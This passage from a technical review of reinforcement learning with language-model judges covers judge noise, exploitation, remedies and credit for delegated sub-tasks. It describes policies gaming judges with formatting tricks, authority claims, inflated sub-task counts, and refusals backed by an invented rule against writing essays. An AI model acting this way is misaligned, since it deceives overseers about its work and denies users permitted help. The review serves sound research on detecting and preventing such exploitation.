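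Reversing every verdict in a group is a mild form of noise, however. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, reversing all eight verdicts still gives them equal scores, so the policy rightly learns nothing from them. If each verdict instead has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, 57% of such groups contain at least one wrong verdict, and those groups update the policy on noise alone. This may be why independent errors did more harm at the same error rate.

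| What was reversed, 10% of the time | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| All verdicts on a group of attempts | 0.891 |
| One test's verdicts on the whole group | 0.893 |
| All verdicts on one attempt | 0.864 |
| One test's verdict on one attempt | 0.854 |

A judge that reads reports one at a time is more likely to make separate errors, so the 20% or 30% tolerance is probably too optimistic for it. Each of the last three rows of the table is based on only two runs.

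The errors in these experiments also changed each time the same problem came up, so the policy had no consistent error to exploit. To get more realistic errors, the researchers asked language models to predict, without running the code, which tests would pass. A policy trained on a 30-billion-parameter judge's predictions reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing work, but the smaller one accepted more failing work. Each result comes from a single run.

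Researchers also disagree about how harmless random noise is. In mathematics, one group found that Qwen models could learn even from incorrect rewards, but Zhu and Kang argue in a rebuttal that noise does hurt performance.

### Cheap judges with written criteria

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) studied real judges on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question came with a rubric, and the judge decided whether an answer met each criterion. The researchers screened 52 models as judges, selected 12, and trained Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on those judges' verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored the trained models.

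Policies trained on the verdicts of Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, scored on average 1 point below those trained on the best judge in each comparison and captured 95% of the available improvement. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the training results, so the 1-point figure is somewhat optimistic. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost \$0.45 with Gemma and \$133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, which graded one criterion at a time. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy instead gave scores that averaged 2.7 points below the best. On the mixed medical questions, this rule fell 6.2 points short and captured less than half of the improvement.

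Agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict which judge would train the best policy. Agreement here is measured by F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of the judge's acceptances that were right. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. Gemma was one of the best judges to train on, but a copy of Qwen3 8B trained on the original's verdicts ended up worse than before training. Training on LFM2 24B, a much weaker judge with an F1 of 0.54, also made the smallest policy worse.

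The Qwen judge's failure is consistent with the idea that a judge's reliability depends partly on the policy it grades. A model that grades an identical model may share its misconceptions, and so accept the wrong answers that the policy tends to write. The experiment doesn't establish that this caused the failure.

Cheap judges were therefore good enough when they were given written criteria to check and were not too weak. However, the outcome was also measured by language models, so if a policy learned to write answers that impress language models in general, its scores would rise under all three frontier models.

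### Rising acceptance and flat accuracy

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) gave the judge a school mathematics problem and a solution, but no reference answer. The judge had to decide immediately whether the final answer was correct. Wang trained Qwen policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against frozen judges, in 12 combinations. The table shows how seven of the runs changed over 150 steps, with correct labels as a control. Accuracy is measured on the policy's most likely answer to each of 200 held-out problems.

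| Policy | Source of reward | Judge's acceptance rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Correct labels | | 33% → 32% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5B | Correct labels | | 61% → 65% |

No combination raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any time during training. In the control, correct labels raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems, so the judges did hold that policy back. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points from correct labels, which could be chance. Its failure to improve under the 3B judge is therefore weak evidence against that judge, even though the run had one of the largest rises in acceptance. The collapse to 2% under the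 1B judge is stronger evidence, since nothing similar happened with correct labels.

The accepted mistakes were ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge scored this solution 0.82 out of 1.

Before training, these judges seemed somewhat able to tell correct answers from wrong ones. With its threshold set to accept 80% of correct answers, the 3B judge accepted 27% of the 0.5B policy's wrong ones. That gap should have allowed steady learning if the errors had been random. But by steps 101 to 150 of training, the judge accepted 86% of the wrong answers.

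A rise in training accuracy could also have misled a designer. With the 3B judge, the accuracy of the 0.5B policy's sampled training answers rose from 24% to 39% before falling again. Wang attributed most of the rise to the policy giving its most frequent answers more consistently, since the accuracy of those answers hardly changed. Training on correct labels produced the same early rise.

How much a policy can gain from exploitation depends on how often it is wrong. Let $p$ be its accuracy, and $a$ and $b$ the judge's hit and false-acceptance rates. Zhou writes the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy as

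$$(1-p)\,b-p\,(1-a)$$

which can't exceed $1-p$. In Zhou's self-grading experiment, where accuracy stayed near 20%, the difference reached 74 points out of a possible 80. With an accuracy of 84%, the limit was 16 points and the difference was 9.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge can have many flaws, and a policy will not find all of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy finds first. Their judges compared mathematics answers with a reference answer, which should be easy, but some accepted a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:", or a bare assertion that the answer was correct.

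The policy can learn to use a flaw only if it sometimes produces the right pattern and the judge then rewards it. The researchers therefore define a pattern's exposure as

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\text{how often the policy produces the pattern}\times\text{how often the judge accepts it}$$

where $N$ is the number of responses in a training step. In one run with $N = 256$, the policy claimed authority for its answer ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms…") in 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time. The exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewarded responses per step. A second pattern, which claimed a proof without giving one, fooled the judge 90% of the time but appeared in only 0.59% of responses, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60. The researchers had predicted step 82, with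 a range from 44 to 153.

The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges, and in 12 of the runs, the policy exploited a flaw. In each of those 12, the first flaw the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It was the flaw the judge accepted most often in only six runs, and the flaw the policy produced most often in only two.

Exposure also explains why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One judge, which its developers had made from another model, had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model. But the more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in one. A test on ordinary answers can't reveal this difference, because ordinary answers don't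 contain lone braces.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting policy solved about 17% of the time, compared with about 76% for easy ones. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. A trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time therefore scores well above average on hard problems but slightly below average on easy ones, so training encourages it only on the hard ones. The training method also divides advantages by the spread of scores in a group, and an accepted trick got about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

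The policy would have struggled to find these flaws without help. Before the experiment, only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns. The researchers fine-tuned it to produce these patterns more often, and runs without this fine-tuning had no exploitation in 300 training steps. The result therefore explains which of the reachable flaws the policy exploits first, but not how often exploitation happens naturally.

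Judges without reference answers are different because a policy constantly produces plausible wrong answers. At the start of Wang's run with the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge, about 76% of sampled answers were wrong, and the judge would accept about 27% of those. That is roughly 13 rewarded wrong answers in each step of 64 answers, or 20% of the total. The claim of authority earned rewards in only 1.3% of responses. The comparison is loose because wrong answers are a broad class rather than a single pattern, but it suggests why Wang's policies could find a flaw that no one had planted.

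### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons through an answer before scoring it ought to catch more mistakes than one that scores immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used general instructions with no single right answer, so they used scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of ground truth. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen judges on those scores, trained policies against the judges, and then scored the policies with gpt-oss-120b.

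When judges scored immediately, without reasoning first, every policy learned to get nearly full marks from its own judge, while its score from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this but did not prevent it. When policies were trained against reasoning judges, their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose along with those from their own judges.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have predicted the difference. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had an agreement score of 87.8 with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised this to 89.7, but policies still exploited the judge. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored lower, at 85.9, yet gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained against that judge highly.

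The reasoning judges needed to learn from the larger model's reasoning as well as its scores. Policies exploited reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, even though the 4-billion-parameter version had almost the same agreement (85.1). Longer reasoning also helped. Policies did best when the judge wrote about 980 tokens per verdict, and exploited the judge much more severely when it wrote about 43.

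Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it earned its high scores with the same trick throughout. The policy refused the request, wrote a marker that seemed to end its response, and then added text praising the refusal and quoting an invented rule against the request. For example, when asked for 350 words on personal habits, it claimed that platform policy forbade writing essays. The researchers rewrote the prompt for gpt-oss-120b several times to expose the trick, but the model still gave high scores.

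The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that GPT-4.1 grades, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policies based on Qwen models did not do as well there.

Reasoning made the judges harder to exploit, but the trick that eventually beat one of them also worked on stronger judges. The policy took a long time to find it. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so a shorter experiment would have made the reasoning judge look safe. The result also weakens the evidence for cheap judges on medical, legal and financial questions, because that evidence also comes from frontier models scoring the policies. Separate criteria and three different graders would make this trick less likely to work there, but they don't rule out others.

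### Is the judge too weak, or the policy too strong?

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. Flash Lite could solve 67% of the held-out problems, and the policy soon outperformed it. The judge's scores then rose while its verdicts became less accurate. With a weaker judge, exploitation began sooner.

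That last result doesn't settle the cause, because a weaker judge is both less accurate and further behind the policy. Wang tried to separate the two explanations by comparing judge-policy pairs with similar gaps in ability but different judges. The 3B judge was 6.3 times the size of the 0.5B policy, and the 7B judge was 4.9 times the size of the 1.5B policy. If a larger lead protected the judge, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. But after about 26 steps, it was accepting half of the wrong answers it had initially rejected, while the 7B judge took about 90 steps to reach that point.

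The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones before training best predicted how far the policy exploited it. Across the 12 combinations, this ability had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the depth of exploitation, compared with −0.30 for the judge's lead over the policy, but 12 combinations are too few to show that the two correlations differ. Size alone is a poor guide to a judge's quality. Among judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained against the 0.5B policy, the Qwen judge ended up accepting 37% of the wrong answers it had first rejected, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%.

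The two studies also cover different situations. Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy in all but one combination, and in the exception the judge solved problems about as well as the policy. Wang's results are therefore a good reason to choose the more accurate of two judges, but they don't show that an accurate judge would remain reliable when used to train a policy far more capable than itself.

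### Remedies

The usual defence is a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared it with a penalty on the size of the gradient. A large gradient means a small change in the weights changes the reward a lot. They argue that this is typical of exploitation, where odd formatting can raise a wrong answer's score from low to high. They trained Qwen policies on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer.

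| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge with KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge with gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based check, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to raise its score from the judge by adding extra brackets and formatting tags, and the 1.5B policy lost nearly all its ability to give correct answers. The gradient penalty closed most of the gap between that result and the result with the rule-based check. It adds little to the total training time, because generating answers takes far longer than updating the weights. In one set of experiments, the penalty increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generation took 7.4 seconds.

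The KL penalty worked here, but Liu and colleagues found that it did not prevent exploitation of judges that score immediately. A policy has to move far from its starting model to write strings of brackets, so the penalty strongly discourages them. It would be less effective against plausible wrong sums, which the starting model already writes.

The gradient penalty may have a similar weakness. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could steer the policy towards errors the judge makes consistently across a wide range of answers, because the reward there is high and changes little. They did not see this happen, but their judge had access to the correct answers. A judge that accepts almost any fluent solution makes this kind of error, and no one has tested the penalty on Wang's set-up.

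Another approach is to help the judge. Kenton and colleagues had one policy write a solution and then, with a different prompt, a critique of it. The judge read both, and the critic received whatever share of the reward the solver lost. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with correct labels. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic but declined without it. This effect was more useful than the higher peak, because without correct answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

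The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Training with debate was also slower, because it needed a lower learning rate and used half of each batch to train the critic.

The easiest precaution is to measure how exposed the judge is to exploitation before training starts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin did this with 4,000 responses from the starting policy, about 5% of the number in a training run, plus a test of how often the judge accepted each pattern. Fixing only the worst flaw helps little. When they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, it exploited another one only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in a second. An audit like this also covers only patterns that someone has thought of, so it would not have included an invented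 rule against writing essays.

### From single agents to sub-tasks

Some of these conclusions apply directly to sub-tasks, because they are facts about averages and don't depend on who wrote the task. Random errors shrink a sub-agent's average update, and a style of report spreads if the judge accepts it more often than other reports on the same kind of sub-task.

The earlier judge accepts 90% of correct reports, 60% of confident wrong ones and 10% of honest admissions. If reports on a moderately hard kind of sub-task are 40% correct, 40% confident but wrong and 20% honest admissions, the average acceptance rate is 62%. Confident wrong reports fall just below that average, so they start to become slightly rarer. On a very hard kind, the shares might be 5%, 75% and 20%. The same judge then accepts about 52% on average, so confident wrong reports become more common and honest admissions become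 rarer.

The rest is inference. A sub-task judge usually has no reference answer, so it resembles Wang's judges more than the judges that compared answers with a key. But it often has a transcript, whereas Wang's judges had no evidence beyond the solution. A sub-task also has no rubric unless an agent writes one, so the good results from cheap judges with written criteria may not carry over.

Trees may also speed up exploitation, because they contain so many judged nodes. In the main experiment with planted flaws, a pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation set in. The RAO run on the cooking game included about 147,800 sub-task gradings. In such a run, a misleading style that appeared in 1% of reports and fooled the grader half the time would be rewarded about 740 times, even if it never became more common. The models and tasks are too different for this to be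 a forecast, but it shows that a run of this size could reward even a rare flaw often enough for the policy to exploit it.

After training on GPT-5-mini's verdicts, RAO's research agents outperformed single agents, so any exploitation of the judge did not outweigh the benefits of delegation. But this comparison doesn't measure how many false reports GPT-5-mini was accepting by the end of training, and a main agent that double-checks its sub-agents can keep much of the damage from affecting the final results.

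Delegation provides a warning sign that single-agent training on unverifiable tasks lacks. The root task usually has a reliable check, so a designer can compare root success with the judge's acceptance of sub-tasks throughout training. If acceptance climbs from 60% to 90% while root success stays flat, a likely explanation is that the policy is exploiting the judge. But the policy might instead be assigning easier sub-tasks, or doing well on sub-tasks that don't help with the root task. To tell these apart, someone would have to check a sample of the accepted reports by hand.

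## Completed sub-tasks and useful sub-tasks

Training could still go wrong even if a program could check every sub-task perfectly and the policy had no judge to exploit, because a sub-agent can complete its sub-task without helping the root task, or help without completing it. The ferry example covers three of the four combinations of completing the sub-task or not and helping the root task or not, and a small change to D's case gives the fourth.

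| | Useful for the root question | Not useful |
|---|---|---|
| Did its sub-task | A, which found the ferry's name | C, which found the passenger count |
| Did not do its sub-task | D, if its search for the fleet list had turned up an article naming the yard | B, which named the wrong yard, and D as it was |

An exact check on completion gives A and C the same score, and it gives D a 0 even if D's failed search turned up the answer. The root outcome doesn't score them correctly either. A's report was as useful in run 2 as in run 1, but the main agent made poor use of it in run 2.

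The correctness of a result often differs from that of its parts. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports separate judgments of each step in 1,000 mathematics solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In solutions with a right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were right, so a penalty based on the outcome would fall on correct steps about half the time.

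*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a step's reward should measure how much the step raises the chance of a right final answer, rather than whether the step is correct. One reason is that a model may need trivial or repetitive steps to reach a solution. Applying this to delegation means estimating each node's contribution by re-running part of the attempt, which takes a lot of compute in a tree. The methods in this section use substitutes that take less compute.

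Rewarding C does little harm in itself, since the policy may need to count passengers for another question. The effect of C's success on the main agent's reward matters more, since the main agent asked for an unnecessary number.

### What easy sub-tasks earn the parent

In RAO, a child's score affects its parent's reward only through the delegation bonus. If $\lambda$ is zero, the main agent earns nothing extra for asking about passengers. The update multiplies each trajectory's gradient term by that node's own reward only, so the parent's trajectory, where the policy wrote the sub-task, gets no credit for the child's success. This holds even though RAO's objective averages reward over the sub-tasks at every depth, and a policy could raise that average by writing easier ones.

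With $\lambda = 0.4$ and exact checks, the main agent's bonus in the ferry example is 0.2, because two of its four children succeeded. The bonus would have been 0.13 without C's question and 0.27 without D's. So the main agent gains from an irrelevant question with an easy answer and loses from a sensible request that happened to fail.

To test how much the form of the bonus matters, Gandhi and colleagues trained two agents on the crafting game for 50 steps with $\lambda = 0.4$. One agent's bonus depended on the number of its children that succeeded, and the other's on the share that succeeded. The agent rewarded for the number launched more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary sub-tasks. Its training steps took longer and longer, and its success rate fell sharply after step 40. The agent rewarded for the share trained stably. A program checks sub-tasks exactly in this game, so the first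 agent was rewarded for sub-tasks its children had actually completed, not because of a judge's mistakes.

To see why the two bonuses behave so differently, suppose a parent has one hard, useful sub-task that succeeds half the time and can add trivial sub-tasks that always succeed.

| Sub-tasks | Average bonus for the number of successes | Average bonus for the share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The hard one alone | 0.2 | 0.2 |
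| The hard one and 1 trivial one | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The hard one and 3 trivial ones | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| The hard one and 9 trivial ones | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 1 trivial one alone | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the bonus depends on the number of completed children, three trivial ones give the parent 1.2, more than it gets for solving its own task. Using the share of children completed instead caps the bonus at 0.4, and each additional trivial child soon adds very little.

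A parent can still exploit the share. A single trivial child earns it the full 0.4, even if the parent then does all the real work itself. Replacing the hard sub-task with a trivial one adds 0.2 to the bonus, which increases the parent's expected reward unless the hard sub-task raises its own chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. A policy that learned this would launch few sub-agents and finish its training steps quickly, so the measurements that revealed the flood wouldn't detect it. Fifty steps may also be too few for this behaviour to appear.

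The simplest protection is to phase out the bonus during training, as Moonshot did for the orchestrator in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026).

Graders can also consider usefulness when they score the parent. On DeepDive, where Gandhi and colleagues used no bonus, the rule against pointless delegation applies when sub-agents are scored, and the root-task grader may also penalise an agent whose sub-tasks were not meaningful or useful. The passenger question could therefore count against the main agent rather than C, but only if the grader recognises that the delegation was useless, which is harder than recognising that a sub-task was finished.

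Without any bonus, a policy may never learn to delegate well. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) gave several untrained models a tool for reading part of a document and a tool for launching copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 delegated only sporadically, and they sometimes handed a sub-agent the exact question they had received. Claude Opus 4.6 divided documents more sensibly but launched so many sub-agents that a 100-question test cost more than \$300, and it then overcounted.

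Sandlund trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to delegate by imitating synthetic examples, then tried reinforcement learning in which a judge scored the sub-agents, as in RAO. The results varied a lot, and the policy settled on simpler strategies that made it worse overall. This could happen if easy sub-tasks earned as much reward as useful ones. Sandlund suggests the cause may be noise, which comparing several attempts at the same sub-task might reduce. The experiment did not reproduce the benefit that Gandhi and colleagues found, but it used a different model, different tools and a modest budget.

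### Rewarding a share of the finished work

SERA, the method in which agents write rubrics for their sub-tasks, has a separate reward for choosing what to delegate. Lyu and colleagues call it leaf coverage. A leaf is a node that launched no children. If $L(e)$ is the set of leaves below a delegation $e$, and $L(T)$ is the set of leaves in the whole tree, the reward is

$$r_e=s_{\text{root}}\,\frac{|L(e)|}{|L(T)|}$$

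It trains only the words in which the parent set the sub-task. A delegation's reward is zero if the root task fails, and otherwise equals the share of all leaves that lie below that delegation. The idea is that leaves do the basic work, so a delegation with many leaves below it organised a large part of the solution.

In run 1, the four sub-agents are the four leaves, and each delegation earns 0.25. In run 2, each earns 0. Leaf coverage therefore gives the passenger question the same score as the request for the ferry's name, and could even give it a higher one. If C had launched three helpers to search three newspapers, the tree would have six leaves, and the delegation to C would earn 0.5 while the delegation to A earned 0.17. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that counting all leaves equally is a limitation.

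The formula also gives the highest possible reward to a parent that hands its entire task to one child. All the leaves then lie below that delegation, so it gets a reward of 1 if the root task succeeds. Lyu and colleagues expect trivial hand-offs to score near zero, but this is true only when the parent hands off a small piece of the work. When a parent has $n$ children that are all leaves, each delegation gets $1/n$, so the reward favours a few large delegations over many small ones.

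The training records fit this. When Lyu and colleagues added leaf coverage to RAO in the cooking game, the number of judged sub-tasks fell from about 5.8 per tree to 4.4, after allowing for the updates that needed no judging. So the reward did not cause an excessive number of sub-agents, but it didn't raise the success rate either, which went from 51.9% to 51.3% in the cooking game and stayed at 68.9% in the crafting game. This version of RAO also used a quarter of its updates on delegation, which left fewer for learning to do the tasks.

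Leaf coverage did help in the cooking game when combined with trained rubrics. Agents in this game often depend on one another's work. Full SERA scored 4.8 points higher than the version with rubric training alone, a little over two standard errors with three seeds. Most of the gain came from the hardest tasks. On the next hardest, success rose from 46% to 54%, but on medium tasks it fell from 93% to 85%. In the crafting game, where sub-tasks are more independent, the average hardly changed and success on the hardest tasks fell from 12% to 6%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the reward helps when sub-tasks depend on one another. It also seems to require good sub-task scores, since it didn't help RAO in the cooking game.

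### Adding, multiplying and capping

A judge has to read A's and C's reports to tell them apart, and the training signal has to include the root-task outcome so that the judge's mistakes don't dominate. The obvious way to combine the two is to add the judge's score to the outcome.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, did this for a single agent that edits film trailers. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with advantages of the form

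$$A_{\text{turn}}=A_{\text{outcome}}+\lambda\,A_{\text{judge}}$$

where a Gemini model scored every turn and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the delegation bonus) was 0.5. At first the judge's scores improved the agent's use of its tools. Later the agent reasoned too long and made redundant tool calls, and the judge's scores kept rising while the agent finished fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell. By the end, it did worse than an agent trained on outcomes alone in three of the four kinds of task.

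Reducing $\lambda$ to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept the early benefit, with an average outcome score of 0.447 compared with 0.413 for training on outcomes alone. Most of the advantage came from the longest tasks, those over 60 turns, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. The test set had only 26 of these tasks, and only a language model scored their outcomes. Still, the results suggest using a judge early to teach behaviour that outcomes reward too rarely, then removing it before the policy learns to exploit it.

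Multiplying the judge's score by the outcome is stricter. *HaPRL* (2026) describes a visual search agent whose reward is the judge's score if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The judge can then rank correct attempts, which an outcome reward treats as equal, but it can't give a wrong attempt any reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that rewarding good behaviour only when the answer was correct stopped an agent from raising its reward by getting worse. The guide also warns that if nearly every attempt fails, this condition blocks the rewards and the policy learns nothing. Another drawback for delegation is that A's report would get no reward in run 2.

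A third option is to cap the judge's influence. In *Mosaic* (2026), an agent works in several sessions, and each session's advantage is the outcome advantage plus a correction for how much information the session added. The correction can shrink the outcome advantage, but the training program drops any correction that would reverse it. Oddly, a strongly negative assessment therefore has less effect than a moderate one. With an outcome advantage of +0.5, a correction of −0.4 leaves +0.1, but a correction of −0.6 is dropped, leaving +0.5.

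### A label that blocks half of the updates

Wu and colleagues sorted their research system's reports into helpful, neutral and harmful, and they use these labels in a training method called LEAD-RL. The system attempts each question four times. A main agent can launch up to 16 sub-agents that share its weights. Each attempt gets a team advantage determined by whether its final answer is correct. The main agent always receives this advantage, but whether a sub-agent receives it depends on the label on its report.

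The grader is DeepSeek V4 Pro. It reads the root question, the reference answer, the sub-task, the report, and up to 8,000 characters of what the sub-agent's tools returned. It doesn't see the main agent's answer or learn whether it was right, and it can't search for more evidence. Its instructions define the labels as follows:

- A helpful report supplies accurate, supported information that helps to derive or verify the answer, or it correctly rules out a plausible candidate.
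- A harmful report makes a confident and seriously misleading claim.
- Everything else is neutral, including a cautious search that failed and a right answer with no evidence behind it.

The grader also states its confidence, and the program changes any helpful or harmful label with a confidence below 0.8 to neutral. If $A$ is the team advantage and $c$ is +1 for helpful, 0 for neutral and −1 for harmful, the sub-agent's advantage is

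$$g(c,A)=\begin{cases}\max(A,0) & \text{if } c=+1\\ A & \text{if } c=0\\ \min(A,0) & \text{if } c=-1\end{cases}$$

So a helpful report never receives a penalty and a harmful one never receives a reward. If the two ferry runs are the only attempts, the team advantage is +1 in run 1 and −1 in run 2.

| Agent | Label | Run 1 (right answer) | Run 2 (wrong answer) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | None | +1 | −1 | 0 |
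| A (ferry's name) | Helpful | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B (wrong yard) | Harmful | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C (passenger count) | Neutral | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| D (no fleet list) | Neutral | +1 | −1 | 0 |

(The program then scales the sub-agents' advantages so that launching more of them doesn't enlarge their total share of the update.)

With the plain root outcome, the two updates for each of A, B, C and D would have cancelled. With the gate, training makes reports like A's more likely and reports like B's less likely, although each sub-agent did the same work in both runs. D also does better than B, whereas an exact check on completion would give both a 0. C's updates cancel, so the policy isn't trained to count passengers. The main agent gains nothing by assigning easy sub-tasks, because its reward doesn't depend on the labels or the number of sub-agents.

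The reference answer exposes B here. For questions with known answers, this requires nothing extra, since the program already needs the answer to score the final result. However, many coding tasks have tests but no reference answer, and a long written report may have only a rubric.

### What a fooled grader can still do

Wu and colleagues describe the gate as a filter on the team's credit and not an additional reward for the process. Its formula can be rearranged, however. For a helpful or harmful report,

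$$g(c,A)=\tfrac{1}{2}A+\tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,|A|$$

The first term is half of the ordinary team advantage, which on average points toward higher root success. The second is a reward for the label, positive for every report labeled helpful and negative for every report labeled harmful, whether or not the team succeeded. The gated signal is therefore not gradient-correct, and a policy can gain by writing reports that the grader wrongly labels helpful.

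If the grader had called B's report helpful, B would have received +1 in run 1 and 0 in run 2, like A. The gate limits this kind of damage mainly through the factor $|A|$, which is zero when all attempts at a question have the same result. By contrast, changing a verdict from 0 to 1 in RAO always adds 1 to the sub-agent's advantage, even if every attempt at the root question failed.

The difference is largest on hard questions, where judges are easiest to exploit. If the system answers a question correctly 10% of the time, all four attempts fail in about 66% of groups, and in those groups the grader has no effect, whether it is fooled or accurate. The gate therefore also prevents the grader from separating A's report from B's when every attempt fails.

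The gate also discards information about which helpful reports help most. Suppose two reports are equally accurate, but the main agent succeeds more often after the shorter one because the longer one fills up its context window. The gate never penalises a helpful report when the team fails, so only successes can favour the shorter report. With advantages scaled as in LEAD-RL, the gate preserves only a fraction of the difference in average advantage between the two reports. That fraction is roughly the failure rate, or 26% on a question that the system answers correctly 74% of the time. Reports that the grader rates as helpful could therefore grow longer during training, with only a weak signal against it.

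### How much the gate gained

Wu and colleagues compared three kinds of reinforcement learning on BrowseComp, starting from the same model, which they had fine-tuned on examples of delegation. The path cost is the average number of tool calls on the longest chain of work, counted much like Moonshot's critical steps.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Path cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
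| Initial fine-tuned model | 72.50% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Main agent only | 70.39% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| All agents, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| All agents, gated credit | 73.49% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

The gated version scored 2.49 percentage points above the shared-credit version, but only 0.99 points above the model it started from. Most of the 2.49-point difference therefore comes from avoiding the 1.50-point drop seen with shared credit. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, and if we treat the results as independent samples, the 95% interval for the 2.49-point difference runs from about −1 to +6 points. The real interval may be narrower because the systems answered the same questions, but Wu and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the result depends on chance in training.

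The gated run also lasted 60 updates, compared with 34 for shared credit and 35 for training only the main agent, so its best checkpoint was chosen from a larger set. At update 30, the agents in the gated and shared-credit runs were both answering about 55% of their training questions correctly, with no visible advantage for the gate.

The evidence that the gate made the agents more efficient is stronger. At the same update, the path cost in training was 132 steps with gated credit and 226 with shared credit, although the reward didn't favour short paths. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports reduce how much the main agent has to search again, but they didn't measure this. The benefit may be temporary, since the gated version's path cost began to rise faster after about 50 updates, without a lasting improvement in its answers.

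The labels are weaker evidence, because the grader that counted helpful and harmful reports also supplied the labels used in training. A policy that had learned to exploit the grader's errors would show the same improvement. The falling path cost and slightly higher accuracy make it unlikely that exploitation explains all of the improvement, but it may explain part of it.

LEAD-RL's larger headline gains come mostly from the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The original model, Ling-3-Flash, answered 58.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly when it used sub-agents, and the final model answered 73.5%. Fine-tuning accounts for 14.5 of those 15.5 points.

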